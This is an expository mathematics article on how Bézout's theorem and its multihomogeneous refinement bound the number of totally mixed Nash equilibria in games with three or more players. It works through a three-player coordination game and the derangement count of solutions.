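# Bézout's theorem and the number of equilibria in games with many players

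## The equations behind an equilibrium

Bézout's theorem concerns how many solutions a system of polynomial equations can have. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that nobody can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium in which players randomise is a solution of polynomial equations. With two players, these equations are linear and can be solved with elementary algebra. With three or more, they contain products of unknowns and can have many separate solutions. The number of equilibria a game can have then depends largely on how many solutions its equations can have.

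Some or all of the solutions to the equations may fail to be equilibria. Bézout's theorem counts complex solutions, but the probabilities in an equilibrium must be real numbers between 0 and 1. A player may also do better by switching to an option that the equations leave out.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

In a finite game with n players, player i chooses among dᵢ options, called pure strategies. The list (d₁, ..., dₙ) is the format of the game. The players choose at the same time, without communicating. Each combination of choices gives every player a number called a payoff, and each player prefers a higher payoff.

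The running example is a game with three players who have two pure strategies each, so its format is (2,2,2). It comes from a 1997 paper by Richard McKelvey and Andrew McLennan, and the free game theory software Gambit includes it among its sample files. The payoffs below, in the order player 1, player 2, player 3, are from Turocy (2016), *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players*.

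| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Player 3 plays first strategy | Player 3 plays second strategy |
|---|---|---|
| first, first | 9, 8, 12 | 0, 0, 0 |
| first, second | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 6 |
| second, first | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 6 |
| second, second | 9, 8, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

This is a coordination problem. All three players want player 3 to play the first strategy if players 1 and 2 make the same choice, and the second if they make different choices. Under any other combination, all three get nothing.

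Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each of a player's pure strategies, adding up to 1. A pure strategy is the special case with all the probability in one place. In the running example one number per player is enough: let p, q and r be the probabilities with which players 1, 2 and 3 play their first strategies. The players randomise independently, so the probability of any outcome is a product, and the expected payoff is the average of the payoffs weighted by those products. For player 1 it is

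9pqr + 9(1−p)(1−q)r + 3p(1−q)(1−r) + 3(1−p)q(1−r).

This expression is a polynomial that is linear in each of the three probabilities when the other two are fixed. Nash (1950) described expected payoffs in general as "polylinear forms in the probabilities" in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, the two-page paper that introduced the equilibrium concept. Nearly all the algebra that follows depends on this linearity.

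A Nash equilibrium is a mixed strategy for each player such that no player can raise their expected payoff by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one. His proof gives no method for finding it and does not establish whether there are others.

### Why a player who mixes must be indifferent

Take player i and hold everyone else's mixed strategy fixed. Each pure strategy j then has a definite expected payoff, uᵢⱼ. If player i plays strategy j with probability xᵢⱼ, the player's overall expected payoff is

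xᵢ₁uᵢ₁ + xᵢ₂uᵢ₂ + ... ,

a weighted average of what the pure strategies earn. The player controls the weights and has no influence on the numbers being averaged, since each uᵢⱼ depends only on what the others do.

Suppose that player i gives positive probability to two strategies, one earning 7 and the other 5. Moving a small probability ε from the worse strategy to the better one raises the player's average payoff by 2ε, so the original profile was not an equilibrium. In *A parametric representation of totally mixed Nash equilibria*, Jeronimo, Perrucci and Sabia show more generally that shifting ε from the least to the most profitable strategy in use raises the average by ε times the difference in payoff. In an equilibrium, therefore, all the strategies a player uses must earn the same payoff.

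Conversely, if all of a player's pure strategies earn the same payoff, then every mixture of them earns that payoff too, so the player cannot gain by changing the weights.

This leads to the cleanest case, the totally mixed equilibrium, in which every player uses every available strategy with positive probability. There player i must be indifferent among all dᵢ strategies:

uᵢ₁ = uᵢ₂ = ... = uᵢ,dᵢ.

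That chain amounts to dᵢ − 1 separate equations, for instance one setting the expected payoff of each later strategy equal to that of the first. These are player i's indifference equations, and they don't involve player i's own probabilities. Player 1's indifference depends on how players 2 and 3 behave, and player 1's own probabilities are determined by the need to keep the others indifferent.

In the running example each player has two strategies, so each contributes one equation. Against q and r, player 1's first strategy earns 9qr + 3(1−q)(1−r) and the second earns 9(1−q)r + 3q(1−r). Subtracting gives

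9r(2q−1) − 3(1−r)(2q−1) = (2q−1)(12r−3).

Player 2 faces the same pattern with 8 and 4 in place of 9 and 3, which gives (2p−1)(12r−4). For player 3, the first strategy earns 12pq + 2(1−p)(1−q) and the second earns 6p(1−q) + 6(1−p)q. Expanding the difference leaves 26pq − 8p − 8q + 2. A totally mixed equilibrium of this game is therefore a solution of

(2q−1)(12r−3) = 0

(2p−1)(12r−4) = 0

26pq − 8p − 8q + 2 = 0

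with p, q and r all strictly between 0 and 1. The first two expressions factor because the payoffs of players 1 and 2 are so symmetrical. Player 3's does not factor, and for most payoffs none of the three would.

The range condition can exclude solutions of the equations. *Algebraic Degree of Network Games* (2026) states that, for games in general, a complex solution is not an equilibrium, and neither is a real solution outside the range of valid probabilities.

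### The shape of the system

A player with dᵢ strategies has dᵢ probabilities, but they add up to 1, so only dᵢ − 1 of them are free. That is also the number of indifference equations the player contributes. Summing over the players gives

D = (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + ... + (dₙ − 1)

equations in D unknowns. Some authors start from a larger system. Vidunas (2014), in *Counting derangements and Nash equilibria*, first treats each player's equilibrium payoff as one more unknown and keeps the conditions that probabilities sum to 1. For the running example that means nine equations in nine unknowns. Eliminating the payoffs and the redundant probabilities brings it back to three.

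The unknowns fall into blocks, one for each player. An equation belonging to player i has degree 0 in player i's own block and degree 1 in every other block. In player 1's equations, for example, a term can contain a probability of player 2 times a probability of player 3, but never two probabilities of the same player. The longest product takes one factor from each of the other players, so the total degree is n − 1, or lower if special payoffs make the top terms cancel. The degree therefore rises with the number of players, while adding strategies only adds equations and unknowns.

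| Format | Equations and unknowns (D) | Degree of each equation | Coefficients in each equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (2,2,2) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| (2,2,2,2) | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| (3,3,3) | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| (5,5,5) | 12 | 2 | 25 |

Even small games are laborious to work out by hand. In *A Vector Bundle Approach to Nash Equilibria*, Abo, Portakal and Sodomaco (2025) write out a game of format (3,3,3), which has three players with three pure strategies each. Each of the nine strategies has an expected payoff with up to nine terms, and six differences between these payoffs must all equal zero at once.

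With two players, the equations have degree 1, so the system is linear and easy to solve. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives an example in which player 1 chooses a or b and player 2 chooses α or β. The payoffs to players 1 and 2, respectively, are 1 and 2 at (a, α), −1 and −4 at (a, β), −4 and −1 at (b, α), and 2 and 1 at (b, β). Let y be the probability of α. Then a earns 2y − 1 and b earns 2 − 6y, so player 1 is indifferent when 8y = 3. Let x be the probability of a. Then α earns 3x − 1 and β earns 1 − 5x, so player 2 is indifferent when 8x = 2. The only totally mixed equilibrium is therefore x = 1/4 and y = 3/8. Both probabilities are rational because the payoffs are integers and the equations are linear.

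The equations may have no solution even when there are as many of them as unknowns. A two-player game of format (2,3) gives three equations in three unknowns, but two of the equations involve only player 1's one free probability, and for most payoffs they contradict each other. Vidunas notes that a two-player game with unequal numbers of strategies therefore has no totally mixed equilibrium unless its payoffs are special.

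A third player introduces products such as qr, so the equations are no longer linear. Nash's 1951 paper gives an example, a simplified three-person poker game in which each player holds one card, high or low. After ruling out most of the possible moves, he was left with four unknown probabilities of betting or calling and "a system of simultaneous algebraic equations". One of these probabilities is (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308, which is irrational even though the rules of the game involve only whole numbers of chips. The quadratic that gives this value has a second root, (21 + √321)/10, about 3.89, which is too large to be a probability. Nash remarked that the equations "happen to have but one solution" in the permitted range, which is not true of games in general.

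### Which polynomials can occur

For players with two strategies, payoffs impose no further structure that would make the equations easier to solve than other polynomials of the same shape. Orzech and Rinard (2026), in *Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities*, point out that any polynomial that is linear in each of the other players' probabilities is the payoff difference of some game.

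Each combination of the other players' pure strategies corresponds to a corner, a point where each of their probabilities is 0 or 1. Against that combination, player i's first strategy pays the polynomial's value at the corner, and the second pays 0. The payoff difference then equals the polynomial at every corner. A polynomial of this kind is determined by its corner values, so the two are equal everywhere.

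Player 3's polynomial in the running example, 26pq − 8p − 8q + 2, can be checked against the payoff table. It equals 12 at (p, q) = (1, 1), −6 at (1, 0), −6 at (0, 1), and 2 at (0, 0). These values match player 3's payoff from the first strategy minus the payoff from the second in the table: 12 − 0, 0 − 6, 0 − 6 and 2 − 0.

The table has 24 payoffs, but only 12 numbers matter for equilibrium, four for each player. This is because a player's choice depends only on the differences in payoff between that player's own strategies. An n-player game with two strategies each has n·2ⁿ⁻¹ such differences. They can take any values, so whatever is true of a typical polynomial system of this shape is true of the equations of a typical game.

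### Strategies that nobody uses

Most equilibria are not totally mixed, but the method above can be extended to them. The support of a player's mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies that the player uses with positive probability. When an equilibrium is not totally mixed, at least one player's support omits a pure strategy. If we choose a support for every player and delete all the other strategies, we get a smaller game. An equilibrium of the original game with those supports is a totally mixed equilibrium of the smaller game, so it solves the smaller game's indifference equations.

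The addition is a best-reply inequality for each deleted strategy. A player need not be indifferent between an unused strategy and the ones in use, but the unused strategy must earn no more than those in the support. Nash stated the whole requirement in 1951: an equilibrium uses a pure strategy only if that strategy is optimal against what the others are doing.

When every player uses a pure strategy, there are no equations left and only the inequalities need checking. Suppose all three players in the running example play their first strategies. They earn 9, 8 and 12, and anyone who deviates alone earns 0, so this is an equilibrium. Now suppose player 3 plays the second strategy while players 1 and 2 still play their first. All three earn 0, but player 3 could earn 12 by switching, so the inequality for player 3 fails.

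Intermediate cases combine equations and inequalities. If player 3 plays only the first strategy while the others mix, then r = 1, and the equations of players 1 and 2 become 9(2q−1) = 0 and 8(2p−1) = 0. The inequality 26pq − 8p − 8q + 2 ≥ 0 replaces player 3's equation.

The triples (p, q, r) fill a cube, with the totally mixed profiles in its interior. Each of the 6 faces fixes one player's choice, each of the 12 edges fixes two, and the 8 corners are the pure profiles. Together with the interior, these make 27 regions, one for each combination of supports. In general, player i has 2^dᵢ − 1 possible supports, and the number of combinations is the product of these over the players, as Turocy (2007) sets out in *Towards a Black-Box Solver for Finite Games*. The product is 343 for format (3,3,3) and 29,791 for (5,5,5). Many combinations can be ruled out quickly, since a strategy that always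 earns less than some alternative cannot belong to any equilibrium.

It is also possible to write all the cases as a single system. Datta (2006), in *Finding All Nash Equilibria of a Finite Game Using Polynomial Algebra*, introduces a new unknown vᵢⱼ for each pure strategy, equal to the amount by which that strategy falls short of the player's equilibrium payoff. Three sets of equations then describe the equilibria:

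- for each player, uᵢⱼ + vᵢⱼ has the same value for every strategy j;
- xᵢⱼvᵢⱼ = 0 for every strategy, so that a strategy is either unused or has no shortfall;
- each player's probabilities add up to 1.

A solution is an equilibrium exactly when all the x's and v's are real and none is negative. But the system is large, with 2(D + n) equations in as many unknowns, or twelve for the running example. Solving one support at a time keeps each system small, but there are many of them to solve.

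Polynomial equations and inequalities define the set of equilibria. In 1951 Nash described this set as "pieces of algebraic varieties, cut out by other algebraic varieties", where a variety is the solution set of a system of polynomial equations. Bézout's theorem applies to the equations but has no counterpart for the inequalities, which must be checked for each solution.

### Generic games

Statements about the number of solutions nearly always carry the word "generic". The reason is visible already in a two-player game with two strategies each. Let player 1's payoffs be a and b for the first strategy (against the opponent's first and second) and c and d for the second strategy. Player 1's indifference equation is

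(a − b − c + d)y = d − b.

If a − b − c + d is not zero, there is exactly one solution. In Nash's example, this expression was 8. If it is zero, every value of y is a solution when d = b, and there is no solution otherwise. But if the four payoffs are picked at random from a continuous range, the probability that the expression is zero is itself zero.

More generally, *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) defines a property as generic if it holds for all coefficients outside a proper algebraic variety, which has measure zero. A generic game is one whose payoffs lie outside that variety, so its equations behave as expected. The idea has had several names. According to Abo and colleagues, Robert Wilson wrote of "nondegenerate" games in 1971, John Harsanyi of "almost all games" in 1973, and McKelvey and McLennan of "generic" games in 1997.

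The meaning of "generic" depends on the format and on the class of games being considered. The exceptional payoffs for (2,2,2) are a different set from those for (3,3,3). Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, satisfy exact equations by definition, so they have measure zero among all two-player games, and a theorem about generic two-player games may fail for every one of them. A property can still be generic within the zero-sum class, and the 2026 paper on imperfect recall uses the term in this sense.

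Degenerate games can matter even though they form a set of measure zero. People who design games to model something tend to use round numbers, repeated payoffs and symmetry, which create coincidences that a random draw would avoid. Turocy (2007) warns that degenerate games "are of interest in practice" and that a general-purpose solver would have to cope with them. The running example is full of zeros and repeated numbers, but Turocy reports that it keeps all nine of its equilibria when the payoffs change slightly.

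## What Bézout's theorem guarantees

Bézout's theorem extends the fundamental theorem of algebra to systems of polynomial equations. According to the fundamental theorem, a polynomial of degree m in one unknown has exactly m complex roots, counted with multiplicity.

The count includes complex roots because some polynomials, such as x² + 1, have no real ones. Its roots are i and −i, where i is the square root of −1. Roots are also counted with multiplicity, because (x − 1)² has degree 2 but only one root. Datta defines the multiplicity of a root as the number of linear factors that are zero there, so 1 has multiplicity 2. A small change in the equation splits this root in two. For example, (x − 1)² = 0.0001 has the roots 0.99 and 1.01, which merge as the right-hand side shrinks to zero.

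A root can also disappear by growing without limit. The equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 has two roots for any small nonzero ε. At ε = 0.01 they are about 0.99 and −101. As ε shrinks to 0, the negative root goes to infinity, leaving only the root x = 1 at ε = 0. Telen (2022), in *Polynomial Equations*, states that a₂x² + a₁x + a₀ has two distinct roots exactly when a₂(a₁² − 4a₀a₂) is not zero. A root has gone to infinity if a₂ is zero, and two roots have merged if the expression in parentheses is zero. Systems of several equations can lose solutions in the same two ways.

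### The theorem and its conditions

Bézout's theorem applies to a system of N polynomial equations in N unknowns, with degrees m₁, ..., m_N. The degree of an equation is the largest number of unknowns multiplied together in any term, so xy and x² both have degree 2. The product m₁m₂···m_N is the Bézout number of the system. The theorem states that if the system has finitely many solutions, including complex solutions and solutions at infinity, then their number, counted with multiplicity, is exactly the Bézout number.

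A parabola and a line show why the theorem has to count complex solutions. The parabola y = x² has degree 2 and a line has degree 1, so they should have two common points. The line y = 1 meets the parabola at x = 1 and x = −1. The line y = −1 doesn't meet it in the real plane, but the equation x² = −1 has the complex solutions i and −i, so the system still has two solutions.

The line y = 0 touches the parabola y = x² only at the origin. This one solution has multiplicity 2, because x² = 0 has a double root. If the line rises to y = 0.01, the solution splits into two, at x = 0.1 and x = −0.1.

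Two lines have Bézout number 1, yet the parallel lines y = x and y = x + 1 have no common point, real or complex. Tilting the second line slightly, to y = (1 − ε)x + 1, makes them meet at x = 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is 0.01 and 1,000 when ε is 0.001. As ε approaches 0, the lines become parallel and the meeting point goes to infinity along their common direction.

Solutions at infinity correspond to common zeros, other than the origin, of the highest-degree parts of the equations. For both parallel lines this part is y − x, which is zero at (1, 1). Nonzero multiples of that point, such as (2, 2), represent the same direction, so they count as the same solution. If the origin is the only common zero, the system has no solutions at infinity.

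Two circles have Bézout number 4 but meet in at most two points. The highest-degree part of any circle's equation is x² + y², which is zero when y = ix and when y = −ix, so all circles share two solutions at infinity. Telen illustrates this with a robot arm made of two rigid segments. If the shoulder and the hand are fixed, the elbow must lie on a circle around each of them, so it has two possible positions.

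A slight distortion of one circle moves the other two solutions from infinity to finite points. The circles of radius 1 around (0, 0) and (1, 0) meet at x = 1/2, y = ±√3/2. Adding 0.01xy to the left side of x² + y² = 1 gives a system with four finite solutions. Two lie close to the original pair, and the other two are complex, with coordinates of about 200 in absolute value. Circles with the same centre and different radii have no finite solutions, and each of the two solutions at infinity has multiplicity 2.

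The last condition is that the system has finitely many solutions. The equations x(x + y − 1) = 0 and x(x − y) = 0 share the factor x, so every point on the line x = 0 solves both. They also have the isolated solution (1/2, 1/2). With three or more unknowns, a system can have infinitely many solutions even if its equations have no common factor. For instance, the planes x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 0 all contain the z-axis.

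### Bézout's treatise

Mathematicians knew the rule for two equations long before they knew it for three or more. Isaac Newton seems to have stated it first, and Leonhard Euler and Étienne Bézout independently proved it in 1764, according to the Mathematical Association of America. In *Etienne Bézout on elimination theory*, Penchèvre (2016) traces the general rule to 1770, when Edward Waring stated it without proof. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved several special cases at about the same time.

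Bézout gave his general proof in *Théorie générale des équations algébriques*. According to the French study *Étienne Bézout* (2009), he presented the book to the French Academy of Sciences in March 1779, and Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote the academy's report on it.

His subject was elimination, which means combining the equations until only one unknown is left. With two equations, this produces a polynomial whose degree is at most the product of the two original degrees. The fundamental theorem of algebra then limits the number of solutions, as Parrilo (2006), in *Lecture 9*, explains. With three or more equations, eliminating the unknowns one after another can introduce false roots. Penchèvre gives this example:

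−x² + y² + z² − 2yz − 2x − 1 = 0

z + x + y − 1 = 0

z − x + y + 1 = 0

The degrees are 2, 1 and 1, so the Bézout number is 2. Eliminating z from two pairs of equations, and then x, gives 4y(y² − 1) = 0, which has three roots. But the last two equations of the system give x = 1 and z = −y, and the first then gives y² = 1, so the root y = 0 does not correspond to any solution. Bézout knew in 1764 that elimination could introduce such extra roots, but he had no remedy.

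By 1779 Bézout could eliminate all the unwanted unknowns at once. He multiplied each equation by a polynomial with undetermined coefficients, added the products, and chose the coefficients so that every term containing an unwanted unknown cancelled. These conditions were linear in the coefficients, so he could find the degree of the final equation by counting conditions and coefficients. For the count, he also had to know how many coefficients were redundant. Penchèvre finds no proof of this step in the treatise and supplies one.

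Bézout stated the theorem for "complete" equations, which MacTutor's *Étienne Bézout* defines as equations containing every possible term up to their degree. A complete quadratic in p, q and r has ten terms: a constant, p, q, r, their three squares and their three products. Player 1's indifference equation in a game of format (2,2,2) has at most four of these terms, the constant, q, r and qr.

Bézout knew that incomplete equations could have fewer solutions, and he worked out lower counts for several classes of them. Gabriel Cramer had known a simple case in 1750. If two equations in x and y have degrees t and t′, and contain x to at most the powers a and a′, the count is

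tt′ − (t − a)(t′ − a′).

Parrilo has an example that fits this formula. One equation has terms in 1, x, y and y², and the other has terms in x, y and xy. The Bézout number is 4, but x appears only to the first power, so the formula gives 4 − 1 = 3. For generic coefficients, the system has three finite solutions. The fourth is at infinity, because y² and xy are both zero when y = 0.

The equations of a (2,2,2) game also satisfy the conditions that Penchèvre lists for Bézout's "third species" of incomplete equations in three unknowns.

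### The bound on isolated solutions

In applications, it is often hard to tell in advance whether a system has solutions at infinity, or how many. The usual form of the theorem avoids this problem by giving an upper bound. In Telen's statement, N polynomial equations in N unknowns have at most m₁m₂···m_N isolated complex solutions, whatever their coefficients. A solution is isolated if no other solutions are arbitrarily close to it. The system above with the shared factor x has a Bézout number of 4 but only one isolated solution, (1/2, 1/2). The points on the line x = 0 do not count because they are not isolated.

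Telen adds that the number of solutions equals the bound for generic coefficients. A generic game still does not always reach its Bézout number, because the exceptional set has measure zero among all systems of the given degrees, including those with every possible term. If the structure of a problem rules out certain terms, their coefficients are always zero, and the system may lie in the exceptional set however random its other coefficients are. Telen notes that many systems from applications lie in this set. The indifference equations of every game with three or more players also lie in it.

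### Counting solutions by deformation

One way to prove the bound is to start from a system whose solutions are easy to count and change it gradually into the system of interest.

For the starting system, we replace each polynomial with a product of linear factors with random coefficients, using as many factors as the polynomial's degree. A product is zero when any one of its factors is zero, so we can solve the system by picking one factor from each equation, setting the chosen factors to zero, and solving the resulting N linear equations. With random coefficients, each choice gives exactly one solution, and different choices give different solutions. There are m₁ ways to pick from the first equation, m₂ from the second, and so on, so the system has m₁m₂···m_N solutions. Sturmfels, in *Solving Systems of Polynomial Equations*, uses such products to show that systems can reach the Bézout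 number.

An example from Verschelde (2007), in *Homotopy Methods for Solving Polynomial Systems*, shows the rest of the argument. The system to solve is

x² + y − 3 = 0

x + y²/8 − 3/2 = 0.

The starting system is x² − 1 = 0 and y² − 1 = 0. Each left side is a product of two linear factors, such as (x − 1)(x + 1). Setting one factor from each equation to zero gives the four solutions (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The combined system adds 1 − t times each starting equation to t times the corresponding target equation, so it changes from the starting system to the target as t goes from 0 to 1.

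A small change in the coefficients moves a solution of multiplicity 1 only slightly. Each of the four solutions therefore follows a continuous path, and their number stays the same unless two of them meet or one goes to infinity. Either can happen only at finitely many values of t, the roots of a certain polynomial. In the example, the direct route for t passes through one of these values, at about t = 0.92.

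A route from t = 0 to t = 1 can go around it, because t may also take complex values. Such a route can avoid any finite set of points in the complex plane, which a route along the real line cannot do. The number of real solutions can still change. For example, when a horizontal line moves down from y = 1 to y = −1, its two real intersections with the parabola y = x² meet at the origin and then cease to be real. Verschelde keeps t real and multiplies the starting system by a random complex number, which has the same effect as a complex route. For almost every choice of that number, the paths stay finite and separate until t reaches 1.

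At t = 1 itself, paths may meet or go to infinity, because the target system may have multiple solutions or solutions at infinity. Substituting y = 3 − x² into the second target equation and multiplying by 8 gives

x⁴ − 6x² + 8x − 3 = (x − 1)³(x + 3) = 0.

The target therefore has only two distinct solutions, (1, 2) with multiplicity 3 and (−3, −6) with multiplicity 1. Three of the four paths end at (1, 2) and one ends at (−3, −6). Verschelde states that, in general, exactly m paths end at an isolated solution of multiplicity m. Each isolated solution therefore has at least one path leading to it, so there cannot be more isolated solutions than paths. A computer can solve the equations numerically by following these paths.

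### The Bézout number of a game

A game with n players has D indifference equations of degree n − 1, so its Bézout number is (n − 1)^D. The table also compares the number of terms in an indifference equation with the number in a complete equation of the same degree.

| Format | Bézout number | Terms in a complete equation | Terms in an indifference equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 1² = 1 | 3 | 2 |
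| (2,2,2) | 2³ = 8 | 10 | 4 |
| (2,2,2,2) | 3⁴ = 81 | 35 | 8 |
| (2,2,2,2,2) | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 126 | 16 |
| (3,3,3) | 2⁶ = 64 | 28 | 9 |
| (5,5,5) | 2¹² = 4,096 | 91 | 25 |

For two players the Bézout number is always 1, so a two-player game has at most one isolated totally mixed equilibrium. It may have none. In format (2,3), for example, the one solution that the theorem counts is usually at infinity. With more players the bound grows quickly, because each additional strategy multiplies it by n − 1 and each additional player increases both the base and the exponent.

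The running example has format (2,2,2), so its Bézout number is 8. Two of its equations are products of linear factors, which makes it possible to account for all eight solutions. Player 1's equation, (2q−1)(12r−3) = 0, holds if q = 1/2 or r = 1/4. Player 2's, (2p−1)(12r−4) = 0, holds if p = 1/2 or r = 1/3. Each of the four combinations must also satisfy player 3's equation, 26pq − 8p − 8q + 2 = 0. That equation has degree 2, so each combination should contribute two solutions.

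| Factors set to zero | What player 3's equation becomes | Finite solutions | Solutions at infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1/2 and p = 1/2 | 1/2 = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| q = 1/2 and r = 1/3 | 5p − 2 = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r = 1/4 and p = 1/2 | 5q − 2 = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r = 1/4 and r = 1/3 | (r cannot have both values) | 0 | 2 |

When p and q are both 1/2, only r is free, but player 3's equation does not contain r. The equation reduces to a false statement, so both solutions are at infinity. When q = 1/2 and r = 1/3, the product pq becomes p/2, so the equation drops from degree 2 to degree 1 and one solution is at infinity. The case with p = 1/2 and r = 1/4 works the same way. The conditions r = 1/4 and r = 1/3 describe parallel planes, which meet only at infinity. There, only the 26pq term of player 3's equation matters, and it is zero in two directions, p = 0 and q = 0.

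Six solutions are therefore at infinity. The two finite solutions are (p, q, r) = (2/5, 1/2, 1/3) and (1/2, 2/5, 1/4). Both are totally mixed equilibria because all their coordinates lie between 0 and 1.

Any generic game of format (2,2,2) loses six solutions, as this one does. In every game of this format, the highest-degree parts of the equations are multiples of qr, pr and pq. All three products are zero when only one unknown is nonzero, so there are solutions at infinity in the directions of the three axes. In a generic game each of these has multiplicity 2, which leaves two of the eight solutions finite.

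Larger games may have infinitely many solutions at infinity. With four players who have two strategies each, every highest-degree part is a product of three of the four unknowns. All of these products are zero whenever any two unknowns are zero, whatever the ratio of the other two. The exact form of Bézout's theorem then does not apply, and the theorem gives only an upper bound of 81. For a generic game of format (3,3,3), *Solving polynomial systems via homotopy continuation and monodromy* (2016) reports 10 solutions, against a Bézout number of 64. A sharper count that accounts for the missing terms gives such numbers exactly.

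### Real solutions and their location

The Bézout number is an upper bound, so it does not guarantee that a game has a totally mixed equilibrium. In some games, every equilibrium leaves some strategies unused.

Knowing the exact number of complex solutions may tell us little about the real ones. Sturmfels gives the example x²⁰⁰ − x¹⁵⁷ + 8x¹⁰¹ − 23x⁶¹ + 1, which has 200 complex roots, only two of them real, at about 0.951 and 1.018. Since payoffs are real numbers, non-real solutions come in pairs, related by replacing i with −i throughout. An odd number of finite solutions, counted with multiplicity, therefore guarantees at least one real solution, but an even number does not.

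The theorem also does not show where the solutions lie. Datta constructs a game of format (3,3,3) in which every indifference equation is a product of two linear factors. Picking one factor from each of the six equations gives 64 linear systems, of which only ten have a solution. All ten solutions are real, but eight include a negative "probability", such as −3/64. The other two are totally mixed equilibria.

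## The exact number of solutions for a general game

For games with three or more players, the Bézout number is higher than the exact number of solutions because it depends only on the equations' total degrees. It allows for terms such as p², but an indifference equation never contains a product of two probabilities from the same player's strategy.

A sharper theorem uses the degree of each equation in each player's block of unknowns.

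### Degrees in separate blocks

A system of N equations in N unknowns has a multihomogeneous Bézout number once the unknowns are divided into blocks. Each block is assigned a symbol (h₁, h₂ and so on), and each equation contributes the sum of these symbols, each multiplied by the equation's degree in the corresponding block. The product of the N sums has one term in which each h is raised to the number of unknowns in its block, and the coefficient of that term is the Bézout number. In Vidunas's statement of the theorem, a system with finitely many complex solutions has at most this many, and a system with generic coefficients has exactly this many.

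A small example is

xy = 2

xy + x + y = 5.

Both equations have total degree 2, so the Bézout number is 4. If x and y form separate blocks, each equation has degree 1 in each block, and the product is (h₁ + h₂)² = h₁² + 2h₁h₂ + h₂². Each block contains one unknown, so the count is the coefficient of h₁h₂, which is 2. Subtracting the equations gives x + y = 3, and the two solutions are (1, 2) and (2, 1). If x and y form a single block, each equation contributes a factor of 2h, and the product is 4h², whose coefficient is the ordinary Bézout number.

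Blocks also change what it means for a solution to be at infinity. In Bézout's theorem, a solution at infinity is only a direction. For example, the direction of the p-axis means that p is far larger than q and r, whatever their values. With separate blocks, p can be infinite while q and r keep definite values, which must still satisfy the equations.

In the running example, player 2's equation is (2p−1)(12r−4) = 0, so if p is infinite, r must be 1/3. In player 3's equation, 26pq − 8p − 8q + 2 = 0, the terms containing p must cancel, so q = 4/13. But at these values player 1's expression, (2q−1)(12r−3), equals −5/13 instead of 0. No solution therefore has p infinite and q and r finite, so the count no longer includes the double solution that Bézout's theorem places on the p-axis.

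### The count for a game

Each of player i's dᵢ − 1 indifference equations has degree 0 in player i's own block and degree 1 in every other block, so it contributes the sum of all the h's except hᵢ. Abo and colleagues write c(d) for the resulting number, where d is the format. It is the coefficient of

h₁^(d₁−1) · h₂^(d₂−1) ··· hₙ^(dₙ−1)

in the product, over all players i, of

(the sum of hⱼ over all j other than i)^(dᵢ−1).

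For format (2,2,2), every exponent is 1, so c(2,2,2) is the coefficient of h₁h₂h₃ in

(h₂ + h₃)(h₁ + h₃)(h₁ + h₂).

We expand the product by picking one symbol from each bracket in all eight possible ways. The picks (h₂, h₃, h₁) and (h₃, h₁, h₂) both give h₁h₂h₃. The other six give h₁²h₂, h₁²h₃, h₁h₂², h₂²h₃, h₁h₃² and h₂h₃², so the coefficient of h₁h₂h₃ is 2.

The ordinary Bézout number counts all eight picks. Replacing every h by 1 makes each bracket 2 and the product 8. In general, the same replacement gives (n − 1)^D. The six unwanted picks also match the solutions at infinity. Two picks leave out each of h₁, h₂ and h₃, and there is a double solution at infinity on each of the three axes. With four players there are 81 picks, and 9 of them contain all four symbols.

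Abo and colleagues note that every system with the block structure of a game comes from the payoffs of some game. The equations of a generic game are therefore typical of systems with the same block degrees, though exceptional among systems with the same total degrees. This means that a generic game has exactly c(d) candidates. Abo and colleagues confirmed this by exact computation for one game of format (3,3,3), which has ten candidates. In *Polynomial systems arising from Nash equilibria*, Portakal found ten numerically for another game of that format.

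### Why the picks are derangements

Some games have equations that factor completely, and there each successful pick corresponds to an actual solution. Suppose that every player has two strategies and that each player's indifference equation is a product of linear factors, one for each other player's probability. With three players, the equations look like this:

(q − a)(r − b) = 0

(p − c)(r − d) = 0

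(p − e)(q − f) = 0

As before, we choose one factor from each equation and set it to zero. Each factor fixes one probability. If the three factors contain three different unknowns, there is exactly one solution. If two of them contain the same unknown, they require different values for it, so there is no finite solution.

A successful choice matches each player's equation with another player's probability, so it is a derangement, a rearrangement of the players that leaves none in place. Three players have two derangements, because each player's equation must fix the probability of the next player around a circle, in one direction or the other.

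The running example follows this pattern even though only two of its equations factor. Its two solutions correspond to the two directions around the circle. In the first solution, (2/5, 1/2, 1/3), the equations of players 1, 2 and 3 fix q, r and p respectively. In the second, (1/2, 2/5, 1/4), they fix r, p and q.

For n players with two strategies each, the count is the number of derangements of n objects:

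!n = n!(1 − 1/1! + 1/2! − 1/3! + ... ± 1/n!).

The sum in parentheses approaches 1/e, where e ≈ 2.718, and !n is the whole number nearest to n!/e. Each value is also n times the previous one, plus 1 if n is even or minus 1 if n is odd. Starting from !2 = 1, this gives 2, 9, 44, 265 and 1,854 for three to seven players.

A player with more than two strategies has several free probabilities, and fixing them all takes as many linear equations as there are probabilities. This is why only ten of the 64 linear systems in Datta's factored game of format (3,3,3) had a solution. Those ten impose exactly two linear equations on each player's two free probabilities. Every other system imposes at least three on some player's probabilities, and these equations contradict each other.

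### The count as a card deal

McKelvey and McLennan (1997) derived the count for games of any format in *The Maximal Number of Regular Totally Mixed Nash Equilibria*. They remove one strategy from each player's list, then count the ways to redistribute the remaining strategies so that each player receives as many as they contributed, but none of their own. This count is the maximum number of regular totally mixed equilibria, where "regular" excludes solutions that have merged. They also constructed games that reach the maximum.

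Vidunas describes the same count with a card game. Player i brings dᵢ − 1 cards, someone shuffles all the cards together, and each player gets back as many cards as they brought. The count is the number of deals in which nobody receives a card of their own, ignoring the order of cards within a hand.

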